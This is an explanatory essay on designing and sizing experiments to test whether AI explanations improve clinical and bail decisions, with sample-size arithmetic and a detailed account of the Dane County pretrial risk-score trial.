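# Testing whether AI explanations improve decisions in courts and hospitals: the obstacles to deployment studies and the substitutes open to academic labs

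## What a study of explanations has to show

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of AI research that develops ways to show people why a model produced a given output. Interest in it has grown as hospitals, courts and other institutions have begun to give professionals predictions from statistical models, many of them too complex for anyone to understand. Supporters often justify explanations by claiming that a doctor or judge who sees the reasons behind a prediction will decide better than one who sees only the prediction. Researchers can test this causal claim by experiment.

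A doctor's screen might put a patient's risk of sepsis at 30% and list the reasons underneath, such as a rising heart rate, low blood pressure and recent surgery. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial might also see a risk score, along with the facts that raised it, such as a pending charge and a missed court date. The score might come from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that US judicial officers use for this decision. Both professionals may say that the reasons helped. The doctor may feel surer about ordering antibiotics, and the judge may find the ruling easier to justify. These reactions don't show whether the reasons lead to the right treatment more often, or to sounder release decisions, than the number alone would. To find out, a researcher needs comparable cases in which a doctor or judge saw only the number.

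### Explanations and readable models

Here, an explanation is information about why a model gave its output, shown together with that output. It can be weights on the input features, highlighted regions of an X-ray, similar past cases or written reasons. Interpretability is a broader idea, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Because their definition of interpretability depends on a person's understanding, it is hard to see how anyone could establish it without involving people.

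A developer can offer reasons in two ways. The first is to build a model whose decision logic the designer specifies openly and keeps small enough for a person to follow. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these glass-box models. A points-based score like the PSA is one, since a judge who knows the points can add them up. The second is to train an opaque model and then run a second procedure to explain its output, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. A saliency map, for example, colours each pixel of an image by how strongly it influences the model's output.

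With a readable model, the explanation is the model's own arithmetic, but a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment in which most of the saliency methods tested produced very similar maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. A doctor looking at such a map could not tell whether the network had been properly trained.

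Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, also distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from individual ones, which concern a single output. The doctor and the judge above are looking at individual explanations. The paper lists several purposes for explanations that have little to do with better decisions, including auditing a model for unfairness, letting people contest a ruling and respecting their dignity. A defendant may be owed reasons even if those reasons never change what a judge does, and an experiment on decisions cannot test that claim.

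### The four-way comparison

A full test of explanations has four conditions, called arms, in which the professional decides alone, with a prediction, with a prediction and an explanation, or with a prediction and a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation is random or irrelevant but made to look real. The test includes one because people may take a prediction more seriously when it comes with any reason, even an uninformative one.

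The figures below are invented. Suppose four groups of doctors each diagnose 1,000 similar patients, and the model correctly diagnoses 800 in each group.

| What the doctor sees | Correct diagnoses (of 1,000) | Correct where the model is right (of 800) | Correct where the model is wrong (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record only | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Record and prediction | 780 | 700 | 80 |
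| Record, prediction and placebo explanation | 790 | 715 | 75 |
| Record, prediction and real explanation | 800 | 745 | 55 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 100 correct diagnoses, 80 of which are gained by showing doctors the prediction alone. A researcher who ran only those two rows would miss this and might well credit the explanation with the improvement. The incremental effect of the explanation, meaning the change when it is added to a prediction that doctors see either way, is 20. In the placebo row, a meaningless explanation adds ten correct diagnoses, which leaves ten for the content of the real one.

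The results in the two right-hand columns are less encouraging. Doctors working alone correctly diagnose 140 of the 200 cases the model gets wrong, but only 55 when they see its prediction with an explanation. Following a model's wrong advice is called overreliance, and in this example the explanation makes it worse. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the explanation leads to 45 more correct diagnoses where the model is right and 25 fewer where it is wrong. That is a net gain of 20, but whether patients are better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the underlying worry that a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust bad advice.

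Real experiments show the same gap between the two comparisons. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles, all with tasks that have a right answer. People who had a prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but outperformed people who had the prediction alone by only 0.09. This second difference was 0.05 in experiments with a low risk of bias, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The two pooled averages come from different sets of comparisons, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, most of the benefit of an explained prediction seems to come from the prediction itself.

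Few researchers run all four arms. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that most work in the field consists of simple user surveys that compare an explanation with no explanation. *Position* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explanation papers with user studies and found that most lacked features such as a baseline comparison or placebo explanations. A team that runs every arm must also prevent one arm from affecting another. A doctor who has read fifty explanations may remember their lessons on the fifty-first case, when the screen shows only a number. This carryover from the treatment to the comparison condition, called contamination, makes an explanation that teaches doctors something look less useful than it is.

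### What users say, understand and decide, and what happens next

Once the study arms are in place, the researcher still has to choose what to measure, and an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

The simplest option is to ask users what they think, but their approval may not show that they understand the explanations. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reviews healthcare professionals' views. The professionals regarded systems with explanations as useful for clinical decisions, but many participants found the explanations hard to interpret, particularly SHAP values, which attribute part of a prediction to each input.

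Forward simulation tests comprehension by asking people to look at a case and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. *CoAX (2026)* used this test in two sessions of ten trials per participant. On every trial, the participant first guessed the AI's output without an explanation. In sessions with explanations, the participant then guessed again with one on the screen. The AI's actual output appeared last. The difference between the two guesses indicates what the explanation conveyed about the model. It reveals much less about the quality of a decision, because a judge could learn to predict a risk score perfectly and still give it far too much weight.

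Measuring decisions comes closer to testing whether explanations help. The researcher records whether the doctor ordered the antibiotics or the judge released the defendant, and compares the arms of the study. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that most papers measure understanding, trust and performance. Performance can mean accuracy on cases with a known answer, which is a fair test of a diagnosis. A bail decision has no known answer when the judge makes it, so researchers can't tell whether a change in the release rate is good or bad until they know what happened afterwards.

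The last measure is what happens to the patient or the defendant, such as recovery, complications, a missed court date or a new arrest. Most people have this in mind when they ask whether explanations help, but it is the slowest and most difficult measure to observe. The judge's decision determines which outcomes a researcher can see, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Outcomes also depend on much besides the decision, so a real improvement in judgement may change them only slightly.

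### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three categories, still used by researchers, according to how much of the real situation they keep. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors diagnosing patients with a particular disease. *Interpretability and Explainability (2020)* describes comparing the performance of doctors who have the system's help against a reasonable baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim would add a demanding extra baseline based on how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task.

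Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people, but on a simplified task. The participants can be laypeople, so the experiment costs less and can be much larger. A researcher might show them two explanations and ask which is better, or give them an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output (forward simulation).

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a formal property as a stand-in for quality, for instance by showing that a new method produces models that rely on fewer features than competing methods do. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the type of model, where a method is immature, or where human experiments would be unethical. They also recognize that it is appealing because experiments with people require time, money and ethics approval that a machine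 learning researcher may not have.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's top category includes experts working on a simpler or partial version of the task, so it covers both vignette studies and deployment studies. In a vignette study, professionals decide written or reconstructed cases, and their decisions affect no one. A deployment study measures the effect during live decisions with real consequences. A judge may rely on a score differently when a real defendant could go to jail. Any study short of deployment can be called a proxy evaluation, because it replaces the real users, task, cases, consequences or outcome with something easier to obtain. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the question of which proxies suit which real applications as an open problem, and later experiments have shown that some proxies lead to the wrong conclusion.

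### How rarely anyone tests explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) counts how many papers on explainable AI report an evaluation with people. The team spent three months working with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints. They found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable, interpretable or transparent AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase that suggested human testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people with a background in the field scored each of the 253. They set 16 aside as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109 and found one in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30 or 40%.

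That 0.7% is best treated as a minimum. Suh and colleagues did not open the other 18,000 papers, each of which counts as having no human test. Their search required a word like "human" or "user" next to a word like "experiment", "test" or "interview", but the list did not include "study". It would therefore miss an abstract whose only such phrase was "a user study", or one that reports a test with twelve radiologists. The total also includes papers that discuss transparent AI without proposing an explanation that anyone could test, which lowers the rate. Pičulin and colleagues collected 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, though the two teams may not have searched the same literature. Suh and colleagues anticipate this sort of objection, noting that if their search had missed nine in every ten human evaluations, the true rate would still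 be only 7%.

A newer count by Moshkovitz and colleagues is somewhat higher. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. About 11% claimed a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. The language model agreed with the researchers on 88% of 25 sampled answers, but that sample is too small to be a strong check. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Suh and colleagues cite an older review of 300 conference papers, in which one in five were evaluated with users. The share depends on which papers are counted, but in all three counts only a small minority test their explanations on people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving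 Data (2026)* still describes evaluation without people as the dominant approach.

Human evaluations can also be minimal. Among the 128 papers that passed, Suh and colleagues found 13 that did not report how many people took part and several that relied on two or three experts. In many, the evaluation consisted only of asking people whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was plainly worse.

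Evidence about decisions is even scarcer. Haag assessed 444 reports in full while looking for experiments to pool. Of these, 101 did not measure how well people performed the task, and another 82 had no suitable control group. Only 27 articles remained, although Haag also excluded some for statistical reasons, such as testing the same participants under several conditions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for medical images taken where the patient is treated. Fifteen did not mention explanations, three used them only during development, and two showed them to clinicians. None of the 20 checked whether clinicians understood the explanations or whether any decision changed because of them.

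## Designing the comparison and counting the cases it needs

Before running the four-way comparison on live decisions, a researcher has to choose the outcome, what to randomise, the arms and the length of the study. These choices determine how many cases the study needs. A hospital or court may have enough cases to study one outcome but far too few to study another.

### The outcome

A hospital that wants to test explanations on its sepsis screen could count antibiotic orders, correct treatment decisions or deaths. Order counts are ready the same day but don't show whether the orders were right, and deaths depend on many things besides the decision. The best main outcome is usually the correct decision, meaning antibiotics for patients who had sepsis and none for patients who didn't. This requires someone who doesn't know which screen the doctor saw to establish afterwards who had sepsis.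 Bail decisions are harder to mark as right or wrong, and a method for doing so comes later in this section.

The researcher should commit to one main outcome before the study starts. Someone who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one "effect" even if explanations do nothing.

### Cases, professionals or wards

The simplest design randomises cases, so the same doctor sees an explanation for some patients and only the prediction for others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, that worked this way, although it varied the whole tool and not an explanation of it. Court employees gave the judge the PSA when the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it when the digit was odd. Because each judge or doctor appears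 in both arms, differences in skill between them largely cancel out.

The weakness of this design is contamination, in which doctors remember what the explanations taught them and use it on cases where the screen shows only a number. Suppose explanations raise correct decisions from 70% to 73%, but doctors keep two-fifths of that gain on the number-only cases. The comparison arm then rises to 71.2%, and the study measures an effect of 1.8 points instead of 3. Adding cases makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

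Randomising professionals ensures that nobody in the comparison arm sees explanations, but one arm may get the better doctors by luck. A researcher can reduce this risk by measuring each doctor's accuracy beforehand, pairing doctors with similar records and randomly assigning one doctor from each pair to each arm.

Doctors on the same ward also talk to each other, so one who learns something from the explanations may pass it on. Randomising whole wards or courtrooms limits this, but a hospital has few wards and they differ a lot. If two of eight wards are intensive care units and the researcher randomly assigns four wards to get explanations, both units end up in the same arm 43% of the time. Pairing helps here too, though an intensive care unit may have no close match.

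Another option is to have every professional work one month with explanations and one month without, in random order. This balances skill between the two conditions, but a doctor who starts with explanations still uses what they learned from them in the second month. Only the first month's comparison avoids this problem, and using that month alone is the same as randomising professionals.

### When the share of cases with the aid matters

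This kind of contamination comes from what an explanation teaches. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) raise the separate problem that a judge's attention to an aid may depend on how often it appears. A judge who gets a risk score in half of all cases might ignore it even then, preferring a routine that works in every case. The study would then measure the response to a score that appears half the time, but the court wants to know what would happen if it always appeared.

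In their model, when the score recommends something the judge would not have done, the judge follows it with probability b + a × (share of earlier cases with the score). Here b is the judge's starting willingness to follow the score, and a is how much familiarity with it can add to that willingness. If b = 0.2 and a = 0.4 (invented values), a judge who sees the score in half of cases follows it in 40% of disagreements, and a judge who always sees it follows it in 60%. If always following the score would raise the detention rate by 20 points, a study that randomly shows each judge the score in half of cases will measure a rise of 8 points. A study that always shows the score to one judge and never to another will measure 12 points, which is also the rise the court would get by adopting the score.

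Randomising cases can also overstate the effect of a risk score. This happens if judges respond less the more often they see the score, either because they have a limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings or because they lose trust as they see its mistakes. Raji and Liu prove that under any of these behaviours the treatment of one case can affect the decision in another, which violates an assumption of the usual analysis.

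To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu took the 1,891 Dane County cases that Imai and colleagues had analysed, all decided by one judge, and redistributed them among simulated judges who followed these rules. In one simulation with two judges, they compared splitting the cases that had a PSA evenly with giving them all to one judge. This changed the estimated effect on decisions by a factor of up to ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The tenfold figure needs caution because the data include only 154 non-white women, and a small, noisy starting estimate can easily produce a large ratio. The simulated judges also follow rules set by Raji and Liu, who present the simulations as a numerical illustration of their model.

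Researchers still dispute whether the real judge behaved like this. Imai and colleagues tested for interference between cases and found no sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but kept the share with a PSA at about half, so it could not detect a response to the share itself. They also found that on days when more cases came with a PSA, the judge agreed with it somewhat more often in those cases (a correlation of 0.26), but they call this far from conclusive.

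For explanations, the safest design randomises at two levels, the doctor and the case. Some doctors see an explanation in every case, some in half of their cases and some never. The researcher can then compare the cases in which the half-exposed doctors saw only a prediction with the cases of doctors who never saw an explanation. Any difference directly measures the leak, meaning the effect of explanations on decisions in cases shown without them. Raji and Liu call for more two-level studies, which need many professionals.

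### Arms and length

Measuring the incremental effect requires only two of the four arms, the prediction alone and the prediction with an explanation. A hospital that has already committed to its model may not need the arm in which doctors work unaided. Dropping the placebo arm is a greater loss, because the study can then no longer isolate the effect of the explanation's content. But few hospitals are likely to accept a placebo arm in live care, since it involves giving doctors reasons that the researcher knows are meaningless.

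A study's length affects what it measures as well as how many cases it collects. Doctors may read every explanation in the first weeks because it is new, and later stop looking. They may also get better at using explanations. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), people who learn the right answer after each case become better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's. A radiologist may get a biopsy result within days, while a judge may wait months to hear about a new arrest or never hear at all. A long study therefore gives the radiologist a better chance to learn when to distrust an explanation, but if the study randomises cases, contamination also has more time to build up. Reporting early and late months separately would show either trend, but each result would be less precise because it would be based on fewer cases.

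Outcomes that take time to appear make a study longer. Dane County assigned cases for about 30 months and then planned to follow each defendant for two years.

### How many cases a difference in decisions takes

By convention, researchers plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it is real. They combine this with a 5% two-sided threshold, which gives a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none. If the share of correct decisions is p₁ in one arm and p₂ in the other, the number of cases per arm is approximately

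7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold. For a rise from 70% to 73%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197) ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,550 cases per arm. Because the difference is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many cases, about 14,400 per arm.

A study large enough to show that a model's predictions help may therefore be far too small to detect what its explanations add. With the invented figures in the previous section, detecting the benefit of the prediction (70% to 78%) takes about 470 cases per arm. Detecting what the explanation adds to the prediction (78% to 80%) takes about 6,500, and separating the real explanation from the placebo (79% to 80%) takes about 25,600.

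Overreliance can be easier to detect than the net effect. In the same example, adding an explanation lowered accuracy from 40% to 27.5% in the cases the model got wrong. Detecting that drop takes about 220 such cases per arm. If the model is wrong a fifth of the time, the study needs about 1,100 cases in each arm, or 2,200 in total. Researchers should therefore plan from the start to analyse the cases the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong.

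These numbers assume that cases are independent of one another. If the researcher randomises professionals, they aren't, because the cases of a careful doctor tend to go well together and those of a careless one tend to go badly. The intra-class correlation measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in correctness that lies between professionals. It determines the design effect, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

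design effect = 1 + (cases per professional − 1) × intra-class correlation

With 100 cases per professional and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. Each arm therefore needs about 10,600 cases instead of 3,550, from 106 professionals. The table varies these assumptions for the same rise from 70% to 73%.

| What the researcher randomises | Cases from each | Intra-class correlation | Design effect | Cases per arm | Professionals or wards per arm |
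|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 20 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 4,900 | 245 |
| Professionals | 100 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 7,100 | 71 |
| Professionals | 100 | 0.02 | 2.98 | 10,600 | 106 |
| Professionals | 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 21,100 | 212 |
| Wards | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20.98 | 74,500 | 75 |

Collecting more cases from each professional soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.02, one doctor's cases provide no more information than 50 independent cases, however many the doctor decides, so the study needs at least 71 doctors per arm, or 142 in total. Many hospitals don't have 142 doctors who use the same tool for the same decision, and few courts have 142 judges who rule on bail.

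Randomising cases avoids this inflation as long as explanations help all professionals about equally, but contamination also raises the number of cases needed. In the earlier example, where the measured effect shrank from 3 points to 1.8, the study would need about 9,700 cases per arm, nearly as many as the 10,600 for randomising professionals. If less than about 40% of the gain carries over to the control cases, randomising cases still needs fewer cases to detect an effect. However, contamination makes the study understate the effect, and if only one judge takes part, as in the Dane County data, the result is evidence only about that judge.

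### How effects shrink on the way to outcomes

A change in the judge's decision affects the outcome only if it changes what the defendant does, and often it won't. Many defendants would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided, and some would offend either way.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that in Dane County, without the PSA, 27% of cases led to new criminal activity before the case ended, and only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. Suppose an explanation changes 5% of decisions, always in the direction that prevents offences, and the people affected are as likely as others to respond. The explanation then prevents an offence in 5% of 5% of cases, or 0.25%. The rate of new criminal activity falls from 27% to 26.75%, and detecting that fall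 takes about 495,000 cases per arm.

Dane County could not supply enough cases. Its *Quarterly Report to the Pretrial Subcommittee* counts 9,574 PSAs from June 2017 to December 2019, and at that pace filling both arms would take more than 260 years.

This is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table keeps the starting rate at 27% and varies the other assumptions.

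| Decisions the explanation changes | Who responds to the decision | Fall in the offence rate (points) | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, all helpfully | 5% of people | 0.25 | 495,000 |
| 10%, all helpfully | 5% of people | 0.5 | 123,000 |
| 5%, all helpfully | 13% of people | 0.65 | 73,000 |
| 10%, all helpfully | 20% of people | 2 | 7,500 |
| 5%, all helpfully | Half of those whose decision changes | 2.5 | 4,800 |
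| 3.5% helpfully and 1.5% harmfully | 5% of people | 0.1 | 3.1 million |

The 13% comes from an earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues, who estimated that some amount of cash bail would prevent a missed court date in about 13% of cases (6% + 7%). Their estimate is for a different outcome, and it holds only if the recorded facts of a case capture everything that influenced both the judge and the defendant. But it shows that the 5% is uncertain, and using 13% as a plausible alternative cuts the required sample by 85%.

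Most of the difficulty disappears in the row where half of the changed decisions concern people who respond. To reach that proportion, an explanation would have to steer the judge towards defendants whose behaviour depends on the ruling. A list of reasons for a high risk score doesn't do that, since a person can be at high risk of offending whether or not the judge sets bail. The proportion is probably higher for some medical decisions, because prompt treatment can change the course of an illness for a large share of the patients who need it.

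The last row shows what happens when explanations make some decisions worse. If three in ten of the changed decisions do harm, most of the benefit cancels out, and the study becomes impossible anywhere.

### Comparing error rates when half the errors are invisible

A researcher could avoid this dilution by assessing whether each bail decision was correct, since a decision can be correct even if the defendant would have behaved the same way whatever the judge decided. Under one workable definition, a decision is correct if the judge releases someone who would not offend if released, or detains someone who would. The selective labels problem makes this hard to measure, because a wrongful release appears in the records as a new arrest, but a wrongful detention looks the same as a justified one. Medical records have the same gap when a doctor treats a patient who would have recovered anyway.

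*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised study can still measure the difference in error rates between two arms. The example below uses invented numbers, with 1,000 cases in each arm.

| What the researcher can see | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no offence | 550 | 560 |
| Released, offence | 200 | 180 |
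| Detained | 250 | 260 |

Let S be the number of people in an arm who would not offend if released. Nobody knows S, but each of these people is either free without offending or wrongly detained. In the prediction-only arm, the number of wrongful detentions must therefore be S − 550. In the arm with explanations, it is S − 560. Randomisation makes S the same in both arms apart from chance, because the researcher assigned the cases without regard to how anyone would behave. Subtracting one from the other gives

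(S − 560) − (S − 550) = −10

S cancels out, so there are 10 fewer wrongful detentions with explanations, even though the researcher can't identify any of them. Wrongful releases, which are visible, fall from 200 to 180. The explanation therefore removed 30 errors per 1,000 cases, lowering the error rate by 3 percentage points.

The total number of errors in each arm is still unknown. S must be at least 560, since that many people in one arm were free and didn't offend, and at most 800, since 200 people in the other arm did offend. So the judge's error rate with predictions only could be anywhere from 21% to 45%, and the rate with explanations is 3 points lower throughout that range.

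The calculation also works when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a wrongful detention counts w times as much as a wrongful release, then

change in weighted errors = change in (released, offence) − w × change in (released, no offence)

Suppose a different explanation makes judges stricter, with 20 fewer wrongful releases per 1,000 cases but 30 more wrongful detentions. If both errors count equally, decisions are worse by 10 errors per 1,000 cases. If a wrongful detention counts half as much as a wrongful release, decisions are better by the equivalent of 5 wrongful releases. The two effects cancel out when a wrongful detention counts two-thirds as much as a wrongful release. Publishing that threshold lets readers who value liberty and public safety differently draw their own conclusions.

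The estimate is noisier when researchers cannot see half the errors. If S in the table is 650, judges are right 70% of the time without explanations and 73% with them, the same rise as in the first sample-size calculation. A researcher who could check every decision would need 3,550 cases per arm. One who can use only released cases needs about 10,700, although adjusting for the known features of each case can reduce that number. Even 10,700 is a small fraction of the 495,000 in the outcome example.

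The original application compares decisions with and without the PSA, but the argument holds for any two arms, including a prediction with and without an explanation. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is limited because it considers only what people would do if released. If a judge sets cash bail and the defendant pays it, goes home and offends anyway, the decision counts as correct even though it did not prevent the offense.

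### If the explanation reaches the patient or defendant

For S to cancel, the aid must also affect outcomes only through the professional's decision, which randomisation alone can't ensure. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the trial as single-blind, because the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge received the PSA, and they note that a judge who mentions the PSA could break this assumption.

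Imai and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for the PSA, because arrested people would not care whether the judge had seen it and might not know. Yet at one Dane County hearing reported in Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, the court official told everyone present that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". Griffin and colleagues add that prosecutors and defence lawyers received the PSA whenever the judge did, so a defendant could have heard about it from a lawyer.

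A passing mention of a score may barely change anyone's behaviour, but an explanation is more likely to, because it contains reasons a person can act on. A judge might tell a defendant that the court date he missed in March counted against him, and the defendant might then take more care to attend the next one. A doctor might tell a patient that skipping tablets raised her risk, and she might start taking them.

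Suppose explanations change no decisions. Judges release 750 people per 1,000 in both arms, and 200 of them offend in the prediction-only arm. In the explanation arm, judges repeat the explanation aloud, which deters 15 people from offending, so 185 offend and 565 don't. The formula counts 15 fewer wrongful releases. It also counts 15 fewer wrongful detentions, because it treats the 15 extra people who didn't offend as people the judge would otherwise have detained. The explanations therefore appear to prevent 30 errors per 1,000 cases, the same 3-point gain as before.

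The hospital or court might welcome such an effect, but the researcher should not credit it to better judgement. A researcher can ask professionals not to repeat explanations, and can check transcripts or recordings to see how often they do. Release conditions and extra tests are harder to rule out. A judge who reads that a defendant has missed court before may order check-ins while leaving the bail decision unchanged, and a doctor may order another blood test before deciding on antibiotics. The researcher then has to count these choices as part of the decision, which complicates the analysis because the decision now has more than two possible values.

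## Running a trial in a court

The Dane County trial shows what it takes to randomise the information a judge receives. Imai and colleagues call it the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions, although researchers had tested bail guidelines on judges in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier. The final report came ten years after the county first reviewed its bail practices. Two similar trials began in Iowa in 2018, and state politicians ended both within a year.

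### Ten years from first talks to final report

The Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024) dates the project's start to early 2014. The council, a body of local officials, reviewed pretrial release elsewhere and concluded that the county might be missing a validated risk tool. Its members wanted one but worried that it could treat residents unequally, so they decided to test it locally. The Access to Justice Lab, a Harvard Law School group that runs randomised trials in the legal system, designed and analysed the study. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that had funded the PSA's development, paid part of the cost.

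Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe how many people had to agree to the trial. In January 2015 one of the researchers interviewed the clerk of court and his deputy, the district attorney, two people from the public defender's office, a jail administrator, a pretrial social worker, a former bail commissioner and a county policy coordinator. They or their successors then attended dozens of meetings before the launch, and judges and the current commissioner joined some of these meetings. The trial needed the cooperation of most of these offices. The clerk's staff had to calculate the scores, the jail and the district attorney held the records of what defendants did next, and the commissioner had to accept a tool that would appear in only half of his cases.

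It also needed new staff. A grant from Arnold Ventures covered one and a half positions for "assessors", who searched criminal records and worked out each score. The county paid for another half position and hired researchers to assemble the data.

The court started using the PSA in April 2017, and the study began after a practice period, in May or June (the documents differ). Based on earlier records, the team expected 3,000 to 3,400 eligible hearings a year. There were about 2,200 in the first year, possibly because police were issuing more citations instead of making arrests. The county agreed to extend randomisation by six months, to the end of 2019.

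*Dane County PSA RCT Update* (Greiner and Griffin, 2018) promised an interim report in March 2020 and a final one in April 2022. The interim report came out in August 2020. The final report came out in January 2024, 21 months late, and the extension accounts for at most six of those months. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) had already announced that the court would start printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, four years before the final report on whether the tool worked.

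### Assigning cases by number

Bail hearings in Dane County take place in a courtroom attached to the jail. A judicial officer called a commissioner sees 20 to 40 people in an afternoon, for three to seven minutes each. The commissioner can release a defendant on a signature bond, which costs nothing unless the person breaks its terms, or demand cash bail. Any method of randomising had to work almost instantly, because a delay could keep people in jail longer.

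Allocating cases by even or odd case number met this requirement. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose a case's arm. The court clerk usually read the number aloud when the hearing began, which let everyone present check whether there should be a printout. The assessors' software would not print one in odd-numbered cases. Greiner and colleagues are confident that all but a handful of cases got the treatment assigned to their number.

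The drawback was that a person arrested twice could have the PSA in one case and not in the other, and a commissioner who remembered the first hearing might guess the missing score. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who conducted the vast majority of the hearings, told the researchers that as he got to know the PSA, he became better at guessing part of what it would have shown when it was missing. He could rarely be sure, because the assessors searched more records than he could. Even so, this contamination would make the PSA look less influential than it was.

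### What the commissioner saw

In even-numbered cases, the commissioner received a paper printout with four kinds of information:

- two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new offence
- a flag for a raised risk of violent offending
- a recommendation on bail and supervision, which came from a separate set of local rules called the Decision Making Framework
- the defendant's age and the criminal history behind the scores

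With or without the printout, he had the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and whatever the two lawyers told him. He could also look up state court records on a computer at his desk.

So the printout already contained an explanation, namely the facts that had produced the scores, and Hanson used it heavily. Greiner and colleagues report that he began with the score for missed court dates and the facts behind it, especially any missed dates in the past two years. He next checked whether the defendant already had a case pending, which the prosecutor didn't always know, and then looked at the score for new offences. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse, and was sceptical of the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence.

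The trial compared only two of the four conditions in the first section: a commissioner with neither a prediction nor an explanation, and a commissioner with both. No case came with the prediction alone, so the trial cannot show whether the explanation added anything to it.

One result is weak evidence that the reasons mattered. Among defendants with the violence flag, 43% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 57% when he didn't, even though he said he largely ignored the flag. Greiner and colleagues suggest that the printout may have affected him by setting out a long criminal history more clearly than the other papers did. That is a guess, since defendants with the flag also tend to have high scores, which could have had the same effect.

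### Decisions moved towards the recommendation

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Without the printout, the judge independently made the recommended decision in 69.9% of cases. With the printout, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5%. The increase of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

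Overall, the commissioner was no stricter or more lenient with the printout than without it. He gave signature bonds in 705 cases in each arm, about 75% of both. But interim figures from Greiner and colleagues, broken down by the score for new offences, show that the printout made him stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. These figures cover 2,262 cases because they include repeat arrests.

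| Score for new offences | Signature bond with the printout | Signature bond without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% | 84.5% | +4.0 |
| 2 | 92.0% | 86.2% | +5.8 |
| 3 | 87.0% | 79.3% | +7.7 |
| 4 | 64.7% | 71.9% | −7.2 |
| 5 | 45.5% | 55.8% | −10.3 |
| 6 | 25.0% | 41.3% | −16.3 |

A researcher who compared only the overall release rates would have concluded that the commissioner ignored the PSA. A trial of explanations could have the same problem, because good reasons should shift some decisions in one direction and some in the other. The full data showed a similar pattern. Griffin and colleagues report that, among defendants with a score of 5, 45% got a signature bond with the PSA and 58% without it, and that most of the difference was offset by more cash bail of $500 or less.

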